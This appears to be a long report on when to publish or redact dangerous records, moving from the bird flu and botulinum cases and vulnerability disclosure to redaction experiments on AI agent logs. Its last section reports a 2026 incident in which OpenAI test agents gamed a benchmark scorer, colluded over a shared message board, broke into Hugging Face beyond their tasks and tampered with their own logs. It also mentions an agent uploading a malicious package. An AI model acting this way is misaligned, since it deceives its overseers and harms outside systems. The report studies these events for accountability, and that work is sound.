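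Secrecy also created a diplomatic problem. Countries where H5N1 circulates share virus samples expecting to share in the benefits of the research. The US board came to worry that the United States would appear to be withholding information those countries needed.

Some participants in Geneva objected that knowledgeable scientists could work out what the journals had removed, because neither group had used new methods. That is a good reason to doubt that redaction would stop an expert, but the removals might still have slowed down people with less training. I therefore find the practical objections more persuasive.

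The WHO group accepted that such a mechanism might be needed in the future, and the US board soon said the need was critical. *Science* accepted a restricted-access scheme for another paper, but not until 2025.

### The second vote

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the US board met again in late March 2012. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

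The majority thought the mutations in Fouchier's paper did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought they did, and that an attacker could use the paper immediately. The minority also doubted the benefits, because flu surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. These experts had security clearance, the full text and a chance to question the researchers, and a third of them still disagreed with the rest about a central fact. An AI company that judges a transcript alone and in a hurry should expect to make mistakes.

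Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publication, complained in a letter that the agenda had not allowed a balanced reconsideration, according to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*. David Relman, who also voted against publication, said the letter raised legitimate issues. The New York Times later featured his chatbot tests.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. By then the board considered the research less dangerous than it had first seemed, but Berns told Holtcamp that the board also "couldn't make redaction work". Without redaction, the board could choose only between the whole paper and a summary that surveillance laboratories could not use, so the outcome is weak evidence that openness is the right policy for dangerous methods.

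### A toxin gene kept back

In 2013, scientists in California reported a new botulinum toxin from a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known, and doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, which contain antibodies that neutralise the toxins. Scientists already recognised seven types, A to G. The team called the new toxin type H because the existing antitoxins failed against it in their tests.

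The scientists asked to publish without putting the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains that the sequence could have made the toxin easier for an attacker to obtain. The journal agreed because nobody had an antitoxin for it.

The lack of an antitoxin was a better reason for withholding the toxin gene's sequence than a general appeal to danger, because a working antitoxin would remove it. But secrecy also limited how many laboratories could look for one. Once other laboratories had the bacterium, they found that its botulinum toxin was a hybrid of types A and F, and that existing antitoxins could neutralise it. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published a draft genome of the strain, including the toxin gene, in December 2014, when the main reason for withholding it was weakening.

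The California team was responding to a real problem. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* reports that antitoxins neutralise the hybrid 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than they neutralise the standard toxins. Still, Lewis and colleagues take the case as a warning that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. They quote a commentary that calls it unethical to impede competitors "for personal, professional, or commercial motives". The only group with a sequence faces no competition in studying it, whatever its reasons for withholding it.

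Withholding was more practical here than in the bird flu case because only a single sequence was missing, the rest of the paper made sense without it, and fewer laboratories needed it.

### US policy in 2026

The US board argued in 2012 that officials should identify dangerous research well before a manuscript is ready. American policy has since moved in that direction. The current rules are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which in July replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

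The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. To fall under the ban, the work must also be able to cause serious consequences for society, which can include an information hazard. Research that could produce one of the seven outcomes may receive funding only after an independent body confirms that it falls outside the ban. The policy also bans funding for research that involves countries or foreign entities of concern.

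Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either gain-of-function category. If a proposal might fall into one, they and their institution must assess its risks and plan how to limit them. The plan can include alerting journals before submitting a manuscript. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

Early screening need not be a great burden. Holtcamp describes a review of 3,444 progress summaries submitted to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2009. The review flagged 2.9% of them as having dual-use potential.

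The policy is much weaker on publication. Funding conditions may limit what researchers release, but the policy only suggests that journals consider special review procedures. When researchers surveyed life sciences journals before 2012, only 7.7% of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use papers. The board had also called for a mechanism for sharing sensitive methods, but the new rules don't create one.

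The policy is still taking effect. It gave agencies until 18 October to establish the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. According to NIH's late-July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency was working with the rest of the government to implement the policy. An earlier suspension of federally funded research in the "potential" category continues until the guidance and review arrangements are in place.

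These rules would not cover most AI logs. The ban generally exempts purely computational work, even work to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The policy also depends on someone reviewing an experiment before it starts, but an AI system can write a dangerous protocol in response to a request that nobody reviewed.

### Warning the maker first

Computer security has a more settled procedure, called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it, and sets a deadline. The maker sends users a fix, or *patch*, and the researcher then publishes the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives makers 90 days to release a patch. If the patch arrives in time, the team waits until 30 days after its release to publish the details,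 so that users can install it.

If a software maker misses the deadline for fixing a flaw, the researcher who found it can publish anyway. Without that threat, the company could leave the flaw unfixed for years while asking everyone to keep quiet. An AI company that finds something alarming in its own logs usually faces no such deadline, because no outsider has the logs.

Supporters of *full disclosure* would publish a security flaw at once. They argue that attackers may already know about it, and that users who hear of it can switch off the program or demand a repair. Other researchers can also check whether the patch works. The obvious objection is that attackers who didn't know about the flaw can learn of it from the announcement.

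There is evidence both for disclosing security flaws and for keeping them secret. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew of them. Those attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, which supports the claim that secrecy does not protect users. But after disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. That increase did not necessarily cause more damage, since many targets may have installed a patch by then.

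Many users don't install patches, though. Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published working attack code for the flaw in April, and in May the WannaCry malware used the same flaw to disable computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

AI shortens the time users have to patch a published flaw. In *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws. It exploited 87% of them when given their public descriptions and 7% without them. The test was small and the model is now old. By 2026, agents under test were breaking into real companies' systems. The result still matters for logs because a short public description made so much difference, and an agent's trace of a successful attack contains far more than a description.

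### When publication helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether these habits suit other fields. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, for example that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed the model to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the critics were assuming that publishing AI research was like disclosing software flaws.

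Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the information anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. Those who gain most are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Defenders also benefit only from information they did not already have, and they still need a solution that works and a way to get it to everyone at risk.

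The case for publishing software flaws is strong. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. The case is weaker for physical locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. The case is weakest for nuclear weapons, because a uranium centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbours build better shelters.

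Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would increase misuse for a significant share of risky AI research. Many AI attacks exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and nobody can change those quickly. They also reject the common defence that someone else will publish soon. If every researcher reasons that way, everything gets published, so they suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

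Their framework deliberately leaves out benefits other than security. This is a large omission for logs, because the main reason to release one is often to hold a company to account. A log could therefore help attackers slightly more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

### Two transcripts

In one hypothetical transcript, an unusually worded prompt makes a chatbot reveal another customer's files. The chatbot is *hosted*, meaning it runs on its developer's computers and users reach it over the internet. In a second hypothetical transcript, an agent develops a way to make a pathogen resist treatment, and a laboratory confirms that the method works.

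| | Fault in a hosted chatbot | Biological method |
|---|---|---|
| Who can fix it | The developer | Nobody directly; others might develop a new treatment |
| How long a fix takes | Perhaps days or weeks | Possibly years, if one is possible |
| How the fix reaches people | One change protects every user | Health services must make and distribute the treatment |
| What the transcript offers an attacker after a fix | Little, if the fix is thorough | The method, against anyone still unprotected |

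Coordinated disclosure suits the first transcript. The person who finds the fault tells the developer, allows time for a repair, removes the customer's data and then publishes. But a model is harder to repair than ordinary software, because a filter may block one phrasing and miss many others. The same trick may also work on a competitor's chatbot. The finder should therefore test variations and warn other developers before publishing.

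A 90-day deadline makes little sense for the second transcript, because a defence is unlikely to be ready by then. The log's holder should instead show the method to the few people who could develop a treatment. The botulinum case suggests that the holder should also let independent specialists check that the danger is real, since a ban on all sharing would leave a mistaken judgement uncorrected.

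A single transcript can combine both problems. If Google's newest models do refuse the requests The New York Times described, the company has fixed a fault, but the older models' answers still exist.

### Information hazards

Removing the method from a dangerous record removes only part of what a reader can learn from it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) distinguishes several ways true information can do harm. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be enough for someone who can work out the details. Pointing out which already public facts are the most dangerous can create an *attention hazard*.

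The bird flu board tried to remove the data hazard from two papers, but the idea that H5N1 could spread between mammals was already public, and months of headlines drew attention to it. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire in this way, because an adversary may infer that a secret is valuable. Lewis and colleagues give the example of al-Qaeda, which started its own biological weapons programme in response to American concern about bioterrorism. Similarly, if a company announces that it has withheld an exceptionally dangerous transcript, thieves may learn that the transcript is worth stealing.

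Bostrom writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, since the benefits of information may far outweigh the harm. He also notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people with access to secrets gain status and power from it, and so have their own reasons to see publication as a threat.

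### The unilateralist's curse

When several people hold the same dangerous information, the most optimistic of them may end up deciding whether to publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose several scientists each have a method that would do more harm than good if published. All of them want what is best for the world, but each estimates the effect of publishing with some error. If even one of them wrongly judges that publication would help, the method becomes public.

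If each of N people has an independent probability *p* of making that mistake, the probability that at least one of them publishes is

**P = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the true value of publishing is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly seeing a benefit. The chance that at least one person publishes is about 50% with four people, 82% with ten, and 97% with 20. Real readers share evidence and often make the same mistakes, so the risk would usually grow more slowly, but adding well-meaning readers can still make a leak more likely.

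If every holder must consent to publication, the most pessimistic one can block a release that would do good. Requiring a company, a regulator and an outside expert all to agree would produce too much secrecy for the same reason that letting any one holder publish alone produces too little.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their reasoning, hold a majority vote or defer to an existing institution. If they cannot communicate, each can demand a larger apparent benefit before acting. In a four-person version of the model, each should publish only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in their own estimate. They can still disagree in private.

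The bird flu researchers and journals did much the same when they waited for the board's advice, though the board then split 12 to 6. In 2005, however, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a study of how botulinum toxin could contaminate the milk supply, even though the US health department had asked it not to. The journal argued that open inquiry ultimately makes the public safer.

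Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own principle. Much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam, though most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful defiance may be more memorable than failed defiance, and that the vote could include the people affected as well as those with access. The second answer is hard to apply to a dangerous log, because outsiders cannot judge the log properly without reading it.

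*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, goes further, arguing that people already face strong pressure to conform and that a general principle of deference would slow progress. In areas such as weapons technology, it recommends arguing from specific harms instead. This is reasonable advice for logs, where a reviewer can often point to the passage that causes concern. But the post underrates the problem of error, since the bird flu board examined specific harms at length and still could not agree on them.

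One reply to the post identifies a deeper limit of the model, which assumes that everyone acts for the common good. Many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had been involved in the conduct the papers revealed. A company with the only copy of an embarrassing log is in a similar position. If an employee found evidence of a cover-up in that log, the principle of conformity could require the employee to defer to the colleagues responsible for it.

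## How redaction works and what it leaves behind

The US biosecurity board wanted to remove the methods from two bird flu papers, but the laboratories with the strongest case for reading those papers needed the methods most. This conflict is often weaker for AI logs, because someone checking whether an agent broke its rules may not need the technique it discovered along the way. Redaction aims to show that reader how the agent behaved while hiding the technique. This is difficult because the same lines often contain both, and because readers can infer a good deal from what remains.

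### An invented trace

In an invented trace, a biscuit factory asks an AI agent to find out why its ginger biscuits go soft, and tells it to experiment only in the test oven. The agent finds a baking schedule that keeps the biscuits crisp, then runs it in the production oven. If the schedule were as dangerous as a weapon recipe, it would have to be kept from the public, but an auditor would still want to know how the agent behaved.

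The table shows the raw trace and two redacted versions. A simple program made the blanked version by deleting every sentence that contained a temperature or the word "oven" or "bake". A person wrote the generalised version, where [M] means "withheld because it reveals the baking method".

| Step | Raw | Blanked | Generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Find out why the ginger biscuits go soft. Experiment in the test oven only. | Find out why the ginger biscuits go soft. [removed] | Same as raw |
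| Reasoning | The middles are damp, so a second, cooler bake should dry them. The owner won't mind if I fix tonight's batch too. | [removed] The owner won't mind if I fix tonight's batch too. | Agent suggests a cause and a remedy [M]. The owner won't mind if I fix tonight's batch too. |
| Tool call | Test oven: 160°C for 14 minutes, then 95°C for 40 minutes. | [removed] | Test oven: schedule A [M]. |
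| Tool result | Two cycles complete, 54 minutes. Moisture 2.1%, target below 3%. | Same as raw | Complete [M]. Moisture 2.1%, target below 3%. |
| Tool call | Production oven: 160°C for 14 minutes, then 95°C for 40 minutes. | [removed] | Production oven: schedule A [M]. |
| Answer | The biscuits now stay crisp. | Same as raw | Same as raw |

An auditor and a thief would get quite different things from each version.

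| Question | Raw | Blanked | Generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the owner restrict the agent to the test oven? | Yes | Cannot tell | Yes |
| Did the agent use the production oven anyway? | Yes | Cannot tell | Yes |
| Did it test the schedule first? | Yes | Cannot tell | Yes |
| Was the schedule safe for the production oven? | An engineer could judge | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| What can a thief learn? | The whole method | It takes two cycles and 54 minutes | Some oven schedule works |

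The blanked version does worse on both counts, since it conceals the broken rule and gives away part of the secret.

### From purpose to list

A redactor should first write down the purpose of the release. Here, the purpose is to show whether the agent obeyed its instructions, so the names of the ovens have to stay. Oven engineers checking for a fire risk would need the temperatures, so no redacted copy would meet their needs.

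The redactor then lists what must not get out, as specifically as possible. For the biscuits, that means two temperatures, two baking times and the idea of baking twice. Making the list requires knowledge of the subject, because a layperson might protect the numbers and overlook the idea.

Next comes the search for every mention of the listed items, including indirect ones. *C-sanitized* (2014) offers a formal definition of an indirect mention. The basic requirement is that no term or group of terms left in the document should let a knowledgeable reader infer a protected item with certainty. A stricter version limits partial clues too. If p(c) is a reader's chance of guessing item c beforehand, and p(c | T) is the chance after reading the terms T, then the terms leak

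**log₂ [ p(c | T) / p(c) ] bits**

A reader would need log₂ [1 / p(c)] bits of information to become certain of c, where p(c) is the chance of guessing it. The redactor chooses a number α and requires every group of terms to leak less than 1/α of those bits. Suppose a rival baker has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the schedule, so certainty takes 10 bits. With α = 2, the remaining text must leak less than 5 bits, which keeps the rival's chance below 1 in 32.

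Nobody knows these probabilities for a real weapon method, but the definition is still useful because it makes the redactor consider words in combination. For example, "two cycles" and "54 minutes" may be harmless separately but informative together.

### Removing, marking and testing

A redactor can delete a passage or rewrite it in general terms. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) compared the two approaches on 514 texts, mostly company and government emails, using 187 policies on what had to stay secret. It broke the texts into 8,053 facts that a reader could infer, then counted how many sensitive facts disappeared and how many harmless ones survived. None of the 11 models tested did well on both measures. Keyword blanking removed 36–52% of the sensitive facts, depending on the AI model that did it, and kept 73–85% of the harmless ones. The best result for secrecy came from two rounds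 of rewriting, which removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts but kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones.

Redactors should also work on a finished trace, because some passages are sensitive only in light of what comes later. When Jeon and colleagues had one model redact texts a passage at a time, it removed 55.2% of the sensitive facts, compared with 64.1% when it could see the whole text.

A good replacement shows what kind of thing is missing and stays the same throughout, as "schedule A" does. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) tested how well four AI models could continue 200 tasks from redacted transcripts. When generic blanks replaced private details, all four models completed 2.5% of the tasks. With consistent stand-ins that kept the form of a file path or password, the models completed 89.5–100%, close to their results with the raw transcripts. This is encouraging for auditors who want to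 rerun a redacted log, though the redacted details were paths and credentials rather than steps in a method.

Each gap then needs a visible mark and a reason, because readers cannot check an unexplained black box against the permitted grounds for redaction. This problem arose in the US government's recent release of its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to CBS News' *What's missing from the Epstein files*, the law behind the release allowed only limited grounds for redaction and ruled out reputational harm, but officials removed many prominent people's names and left some victims' names visible. Redactions in AI companies' reports raise the same problem. The stated reason should be brief because it can leak information too. A thief who sees the label "API key", for example, learns what to look for.

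Before release, someone should try to undo the redaction. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a simple test that gives an AI model the redacted text, has it predict the missing words, and measures the share it gets right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered less than 10%, but it is an old model and had only the redacted document to work from.

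Attackers usually know more than what is left in a redacted document. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) describes a program that searches background documents for clues before filling each gap. On biographies, court rulings and artificial medical notes, it recovered up to 80% of the masked passages, and it did better with more background. The most generous setting included the original text among the background documents, so the 80% figure probably overstates what an ordinary attacker could do. A fair test of a redacted log would use a current model with web access, and the log's owner should repeat it as models improve, because published copies can't be recalled.

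The owner also keeps an unaltered original in case investigators have questions that nobody foresaw. With some preparation, the owner can later prove that the redacted copy matches the original.

### The RedAct experiment

Counting recovered words is a weak test of whether redaction has hidden a method, because a rival who learns that a biscuit recipe needs two bakes can find the timings by trial and error. In their RedAct experiment, Xu and colleagues used a more demanding test, measuring whether agents got better at a job after studying redacted traces of it.

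The study used 75 long tasks from seven fields, including chemistry, finance and software, each with a program that checked the work. The specialised know-how for these tasks was in 154 skill files. Six agent systems attempted the tasks five times each: three Claude models, two Gemini models and GPT-5.2 Codex. They worked under four conditions: without the skill files, with the skill files, with raw traces, or with redacted traces.

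Xu and colleagues tried three ways of using traces. In *extraction*, one AI model wrote a new skill file from the traces. In *evolution*, several models refined a skill file over repeated passes. In *retrieval*, the agent looked up relevant traces while it worked.

The main result is *normalised skill transfer*, the share of the skill files' benefit that the traces passed on. Xu and colleagues calculate it from *step success*, the average share of a task's checks that an agent passed:

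**skill transfer = (step success with traces − step success without skills) / (step success with skills − step success without skills)**

Step success averaged 68.0% across the six systems without the private skill files, 76.5% with them, and 73.5% with skills extracted from raw traces. Someone who had only the traces could therefore get about 65% of the benefit of the private files ((73.5 − 68.0) / (76.5 − 68.0)).

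To redact the traces, an AI model read the skill files and listed the formulas, thresholds, tool choices and other items worth protecting. A person removed duplicates from the list. A model then rewrote the agent's side of each trace, replacing listed items with general descriptions.

| Use of the traces | Step success, raw | Transfer, raw | Step success, redacted | Transfer, redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
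| Extraction | 73.5% | 65% | 67.5% | −6% |
| Evolution | 73.7% | 67% | 66.3% | −20% |
| Retrieval | 71.8% | 45% | 65.5% | −29% |

The negative figures mean that agents did slightly worse with redacted traces than with no help at all, perhaps because vague advice distracted them.

The 17 hardest tasks are an exception to these averages. Step success on them was 51.3% without skills and 63.5% with them. Skills extracted from redacted traces raised it to 56.1%, which by the same formula is a transfer of 39%, down from 53% for raw traces. Transfer fell below zero for the other two methods, but an attacker can choose whichever method works, and a dangerous project probably resembles the hard tasks more than the easy ones.

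Redaction was much less effective without the list of protected items. In a smaller comparison using only Claude Opus 4.6, Xu and colleagues had the model rewrite traces with just a general instruction to remove anything sensitive. Extraction still passed on 52% of the benefit, compared with −37% when the model had the list. For evolution the figures were 23% and −17%, and for retrieval 2% and −24%.

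Xu and colleagues assume that the redactor owns the skill files and can draw up the list from them. This assumption fails for a dangerous log in which an agent discovered an attack by itself, because no skill file for the attack exists. An expert has to reconstruct the list from the trace.

The experiment also tested proprietary skills, such as how to value a company, rather than weapons knowledge. Redaction left 29.4% of the protected items in the traces. A company protecting its commercial advantage might accept that, but if the traces concerned a weapon, the remaining items could include the one an attacker was missing.

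The redacted traces stayed fairly useful to auditors. Final answers, tool names, the locations of checked files and the required output fields survived at 91.0–96.6% of their raw levels, but these figures don't measure whether a person could follow the evidence. Two people rated 50 redacted traces for audit usability, and the average was 6.48 out of 10. On their scale, 5–6 meant a reader could roughly tell what the agent had done but could not locate specific errors, and 7–8 meant the main workflow was clear. Nobody rated the raw traces, so the loss of usability due to redaction is unknown.

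### Clues that remain

One RedAct trace comes from an agent that investigated why a lake was warming. The rewriter removed the name of the statistical method from the agent's own words but left the program's output unchanged. That output still includes a table of "loadings" for variables and factors, from which a statistician would recognise factor analysis at once. Leaving the table in is the same mistake as leaving "two cycles" in the biscuit trace.

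Ordinary wording can reveal who is speaking even after redaction. In 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed that an AI agent with web search could match scientists' descriptions of their projects to published papers. The agent identified the speaker in six of 24 interviews that mentioned specific research.

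Nobody could confirm every match in those real interviews, so Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial ones for *AgentDoxx*, based on public information about real people. They tested redaction on 143 of them in which at least one AI attacker had already identified the speaker. Before redaction, twelve attackers identified the speaker 75.1% of the time on average. Masking names, organisations and similar terms reduced this only to 62.0%, and at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the transcripts. The speakers could be identified from phrases that combined, for example, a job description with a project and a period of time. Because AI had already identified everyone in this sample, these rates overstate the risk to a typical person.

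Paraphrasing the masked text lowered the average to 45.9%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34.2%, although some attackers noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. False details would also make a log useless as evidence.

A more promising approach was to study what the attackers had searched for and train a small model to find the passages that had led them to the answer. Redacting those passages lowered the average to 35.1% while changing 2.64% of the characters. Owners of dangerous logs could similarly use the results of each attack to improve their search for indirect mentions.

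Programs also miss items that are split up or paraphrased. Xia and Park planted 852 fake passwords and other credentials in 200 agent sessions. Replacing each recognised credential with a label still leaked 23.5% of them, because a reader could reassemble those that had been split across the transcript. Linking related mentions across a session cut the leak to zero, but Xia and Park acknowledge that their system does not handle paraphrases. If the biscuit agent had written "dry them out again, like rusks", for example, a search for "oven" and "bake" would have missed it. They also did not test the system against someone trying to reconstruct the secrets.

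### Comparing several releases

Two redacted copies can reveal more together than either does alone. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes a *composition attack*, in which an attacker combines overlapping records that organisations anonymised independently. Even a simple version defeated many of the protections then in use. Methods that add random noise can resist such attacks, but they suit statistics better than a transcript that someone has to read step by step.

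For example, OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) reports that one Justice Department presentation appears six times in the Epstein files, with different information blocked out each time. Anyone can compare the copies to find text that is hidden in one but visible in another. Readers can also detect later redactions. The German broadcaster DW recorded a digital fingerprint of every file in the original release and compared these with the files online about two weeks later. Some files had changed, and DW found that officials had redacted them further or added information. A late redaction shows anyone who saved the first version which passage is sensitive.

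The same can happen with an AI incident if the company, a regulator and an outside investigator each redact the trace in their own way. They would do better to work from one list of what to remove, and to make any more heavily redacted copy from a version that is already redacted.

Separate traces of the same method can also add up. In Xu and colleagues' tests with Claude Opus 4.6, agents completed 49.8% of tasks without any skills, 47.8% when they could look up one redacted trace, and 52.5% when they could look up eight. The gain with eight traces is small, and step success stayed just below its baseline, but an owner who tests each trace separately would miss the gain.

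### Hiding the evidence

Sometimes the dangerous step is the one an auditor most needs to see. In the biscuit trace, the command to the production oven breaks the rule and also contains the whole method. The generalised version still shows that the agent used that oven, but not whether the settings were reckless. Similarly, the public could learn that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI without seeing the code, but they would have to read it to judge how much damage it was built to do. A redactor can add a sentence such as "the settings exceeded the oven's safe limit", but readers then have to trust the redactor, who may work for the company under investigation, so someone with access to the original should check the added sentence.

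Another disadvantage of rewriting is that the result can look complete when it isn't. RedAct instructed the rewriting model to sound natural, to avoid brackets and the word "redacted", and to drop protected values without signalling that anything was missing. This makes sense for hiding trade secrets from a competitor, but it is a serious defect for an auditor, who can't question a gap they can't see. RedAct also suggested replacing specialised checks with phrases such as "validated output structure", which make a thorough check look the same as a superficial one.

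RedAct can also insert events that never happened. These are *watermarks*, harmless habits that a model may pick up if someone trains it on the trace, so that the owner can detect the copying later. One kind adds a command that inspects the computer, with an invented result. Another adds sentences beginning "I verified that", which could badly mislead an auditor trying to find out whether an agent had checked its work. Watermarks may help to trace a stolen log, but a copy meant as evidence should not contain them.

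Models that rewrite text also introduce errors by accident. Jeon and colleagues checked 4,460 statements in texts that GPT-4.1 had rewritten and found that 150, or 3.36%, had no support in the original. Some were probably harmless, such as a substituted name. But an investigation can depend on a single sentence, so a person should compare every rewritten passage with the original.

### Removing personal data

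Personal data is usually easier to remove than a method, because an audit of an AI system rarely depends on who the customer was. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing personal data makes it harder to tell which of several cooperating AI agents wrote which part of a text. Replacing names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders made almost no difference in most of the nine arrangements they tried, but made the task slightly harder in two six-agent arrangements.

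This finding depends on a hidden signal in the text. Each agent had used a secret key to bias its choice of words slightly, and the auditor held the keys. The placeholders left most of that signal intact. Ordinary logs contain no such signal, so their auditors depend on the labels that show which agent is speaking.

In a second test, Nian and colleagues gave an AI model records of failed jobs, with and without those labels, and had it identify the agent responsible using three procedures. It was right 35–54% of the time with complete records and 0–4% of the time without the agents' names. The hidden signal raised accuracy without names to 22–24%. The model was small, and a more capable one might have done better. Even so, redactors should give each agent its own consistent label, though they can replace a customer's name with "Customer 1".

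Removing too much personal data can make a log useless. In their copyright case against OpenAI, The New York Times and other publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations and accepted a sample of 20 million. The publishers say OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with so much removed that the court called it unusable (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, in Ukrainian). They have since asked the judge to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and concealing tools that could search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The two sides could have tested the redaction on a few thousand conversations before OpenAI applied it to 20 million.

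## What AI companies have released and withheld, and who checked

When a company redacts its own logs, outsiders have to decide how far to trust it. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic let a few outsiders read unpublished records. The companies set most of the terms, which varied considerably. Useful points of comparison are what each company released, what it withheld and why, who made that decision, and who else saw the original records.

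### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into this way. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but some that were stuck on impossible tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

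Much of the discussion was about cheating. The agents had worked out the secret text that each task required, but they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They broke into Hugging Face hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI had never set up the check they were worried about, and they could have passed with the text they already had.

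Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. The plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to address questions and gaps they had raised.

Those return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of an intrusion, so the sample poorly represented agents that used the message board for something else. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected with a simple search for the board's address. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI said they were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

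They could also partly check whether the set was complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Most transcripts had small gaps, so the set captured a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board. Agents had also tampered with their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests.

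This check was possible because the message board was a separate record of the same events. An auditor who receives only transcripts has no comparable way to notice that some are missing.

### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and any concealment or collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also chose the dates. The agreement left out the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards, its internal investigation and how training had produced the behaviour. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but weak evidence of whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

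The investigators could not rerun the main model either. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. METR therefore could not test its interpretation of these agents' reasoning with reruns, which Anthropic later used to overturn its first interpretation of its own logs.

AI did most of the reading because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). The investigators used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts and pick out passages for people to inspect. OpenAI supplied the computing credits, worth roughly $400,000. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time.

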